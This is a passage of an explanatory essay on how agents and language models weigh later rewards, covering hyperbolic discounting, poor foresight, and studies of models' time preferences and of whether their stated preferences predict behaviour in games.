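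The exponential assistant may have done better because it was cautious, not because exponential discounting is a better model. Losing the person to the distraction was much worse for the assistant than sending an extra reminder. The exponential assistant understated the person's patience and assumed that reminders were fully effective, both of which made it more inclined to send them. The hyperbolic assistant did neither. A hyperbolic model with k deliberately set too high might have done just as well.

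A designer who uses the same cautious approximation to set a reward will make it larger than necessary. For a person with k = 1 in the running example, the approximation gives 14 as the reward needed two steps later, when 8 would be enough, and the gap widens with delay.

The assistant also has to know the person's discount parameter, k. Moore and colleagues suggest estimating it with a questionnaire about money, but among the data-entry workers in Mysore, choices about money poorly predicted behaviour at work. The assistant also can't use Moore and colleagues' model to decide when to offer the person a binding choice, because the model leaves out preference reversals.

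### Poor foresight that looks like impatience

A designer may also measure an agent's discounting correctly but misunderstand its cause. The agents in Gabaix and Laibson's *Myopia and Discounting* are perfectly patient but seem impatient, only because their foresight is poor.

Suppose the agent's estimate of a reward t steps away is correct on average but has an error with variance σ_ε²t. From experience, the agent knows that rewards of this kind have mean μ and variance σ_u². After adjusting its estimate towards μ, it values a reward that is really worth u, on average, at

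μ + (u − μ)/(1 + αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u².

If μ = 0, this is the hyperbolic curve with α in place of k. With α = 1, the agent values the 10 two steps later at 3.33 on average, so it tends to take the 6.

Better information can change this choice without any added reward. The agent values the 10 at more than 6 once α is below 1/3, so the designer has to reduce the variance of the agent's error to less than a third. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study by Liebman and Luttmer in which older workers learned about the benefits of delaying their Social Security claims. A year later, early retirement had fallen by four percentage points. They also describe monkeys that seemed to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a foraging task with the same timing.

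Better information makes an agent more willing to wait only if the agent had underestimated the later reward. If μ = 8, the agent already values a later reward of 10 at 8.67 and waits for it. But it would also value a later reward of 4 at 6.67, and give up an early reward of 6 to get it. Better information would make this agent choose the early reward more often and leave it better off.

To tell poor foresight from impatience, the designer can add a later reward whose value the agent knows exactly, such as a stated sum of money. An agent whose only problem is foresight gives this sum its full weight, so just over 2.67 is enough at any date. A true hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 needs more than 8 if the sum comes two steps later.

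The designer can also offer the agent a chance to bind itself in advance. An agent with poor foresight may change its mind as the rewards get closer, because it sees them more clearly, but it has no wish to bind itself. The data-entry workers who set themselves targets with penalties therefore probably had more than a foresight problem. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a naive hyperbolic discounter would also refuse.

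### Time preferences of language models

The discount factor used to train a language model may not describe how the trained model weighs later rewards, so researchers have tested models with the kinds of questions they ask people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard set of 27 choices between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. They estimated the discount rate k at below 0.005 for the models, compared with about 0.013 for people. If delays are measured in days, a reward a month away keeps at least 87 per cent of its value for the models and 72 per cent for people. Reasoning step by step made a model with 4 billion parameters more present-biased, but made a model with 8 billion parameters more patient.

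Other studies disagree about how patient the models are. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites 2024 work by Goli and Singh in which language models were less patient than people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. A model's apparent patience may therefore depend on the wording of the prompt.

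Some models may not have a discount rate to measure. An agent that discounts in any regular way should be more willing to wait when the extra reward is larger or the delay shorter. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern consistently. *EconEvals* (2025) checks for this problem. It asks models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum up to five years later, then gives each model a reliability score as well as an implied interest rate.

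Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, when only money that arrived before a deadline of one to five years would be useful. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, chose the later sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 were among those that chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time, though the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

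A designer with access to a model's internal workings might be able to change its time preference directly. The same researchers added a fixed pattern to the activity of Qwen3-4B's layers as it answered, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. A stronger intervention made the model's writing worse.

Questionnaires don't test whether a model will actually wait. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) gave agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a version of the marshmallow test. At each simulated minute, an agent could eat the marshmallow for a reward of 1 or keep waiting for a reward of 2 after about 20 minutes. In 19,200 runs, 75.9 per cent of the agents waited to the end.

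Of the 24.1 per cent of agents that ate, about half did so at the start and half later. Discounting alone can't explain why agents ate later. The reward of 2 gets closer with every minute, so an agent willing to wait at the start should become even more willing. The agents also responded strongly to their assigned roles. At any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. Agents that could see what others were doing ate sooner. When the researchers removed both the age and the liking for sweets from the instructions, almost every agent waited.

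The best evidence on whether stated preferences predict behaviour concerns generosity and the environment, not time. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 fifteen tests of their preferences, then had them play three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner. The models gave the partner's payoff roughly as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost none in the games. Preferences estimated from one game did help predict choices in the others.

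*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports that seven models' preferences did not reliably carry over into behaviour, even though the models stated them so consistently that a single ranking predicted 94 per cent of their remaining choices. A designer therefore can't assume that an outcome a model says it prefers will work as an incentive.

Abels and colleagues estimate a discount factor together with the other preferences, because the same behaviour can have several causes. A model that contributes little to a shared fund may not care about its partner, may discount the later benefits, or may not plan ahead at all. Skalse and Abate describe this ambiguity, and limited planning adds another possible cause. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave tests of models acting as agents to future work, so it is unclear whether a model that gives patient answers will also act patiently.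 For now, a designer would do better to estimate a model's discounting from its behaviour in a similar task, under the same instructions, than from its answers to a questionnaire.
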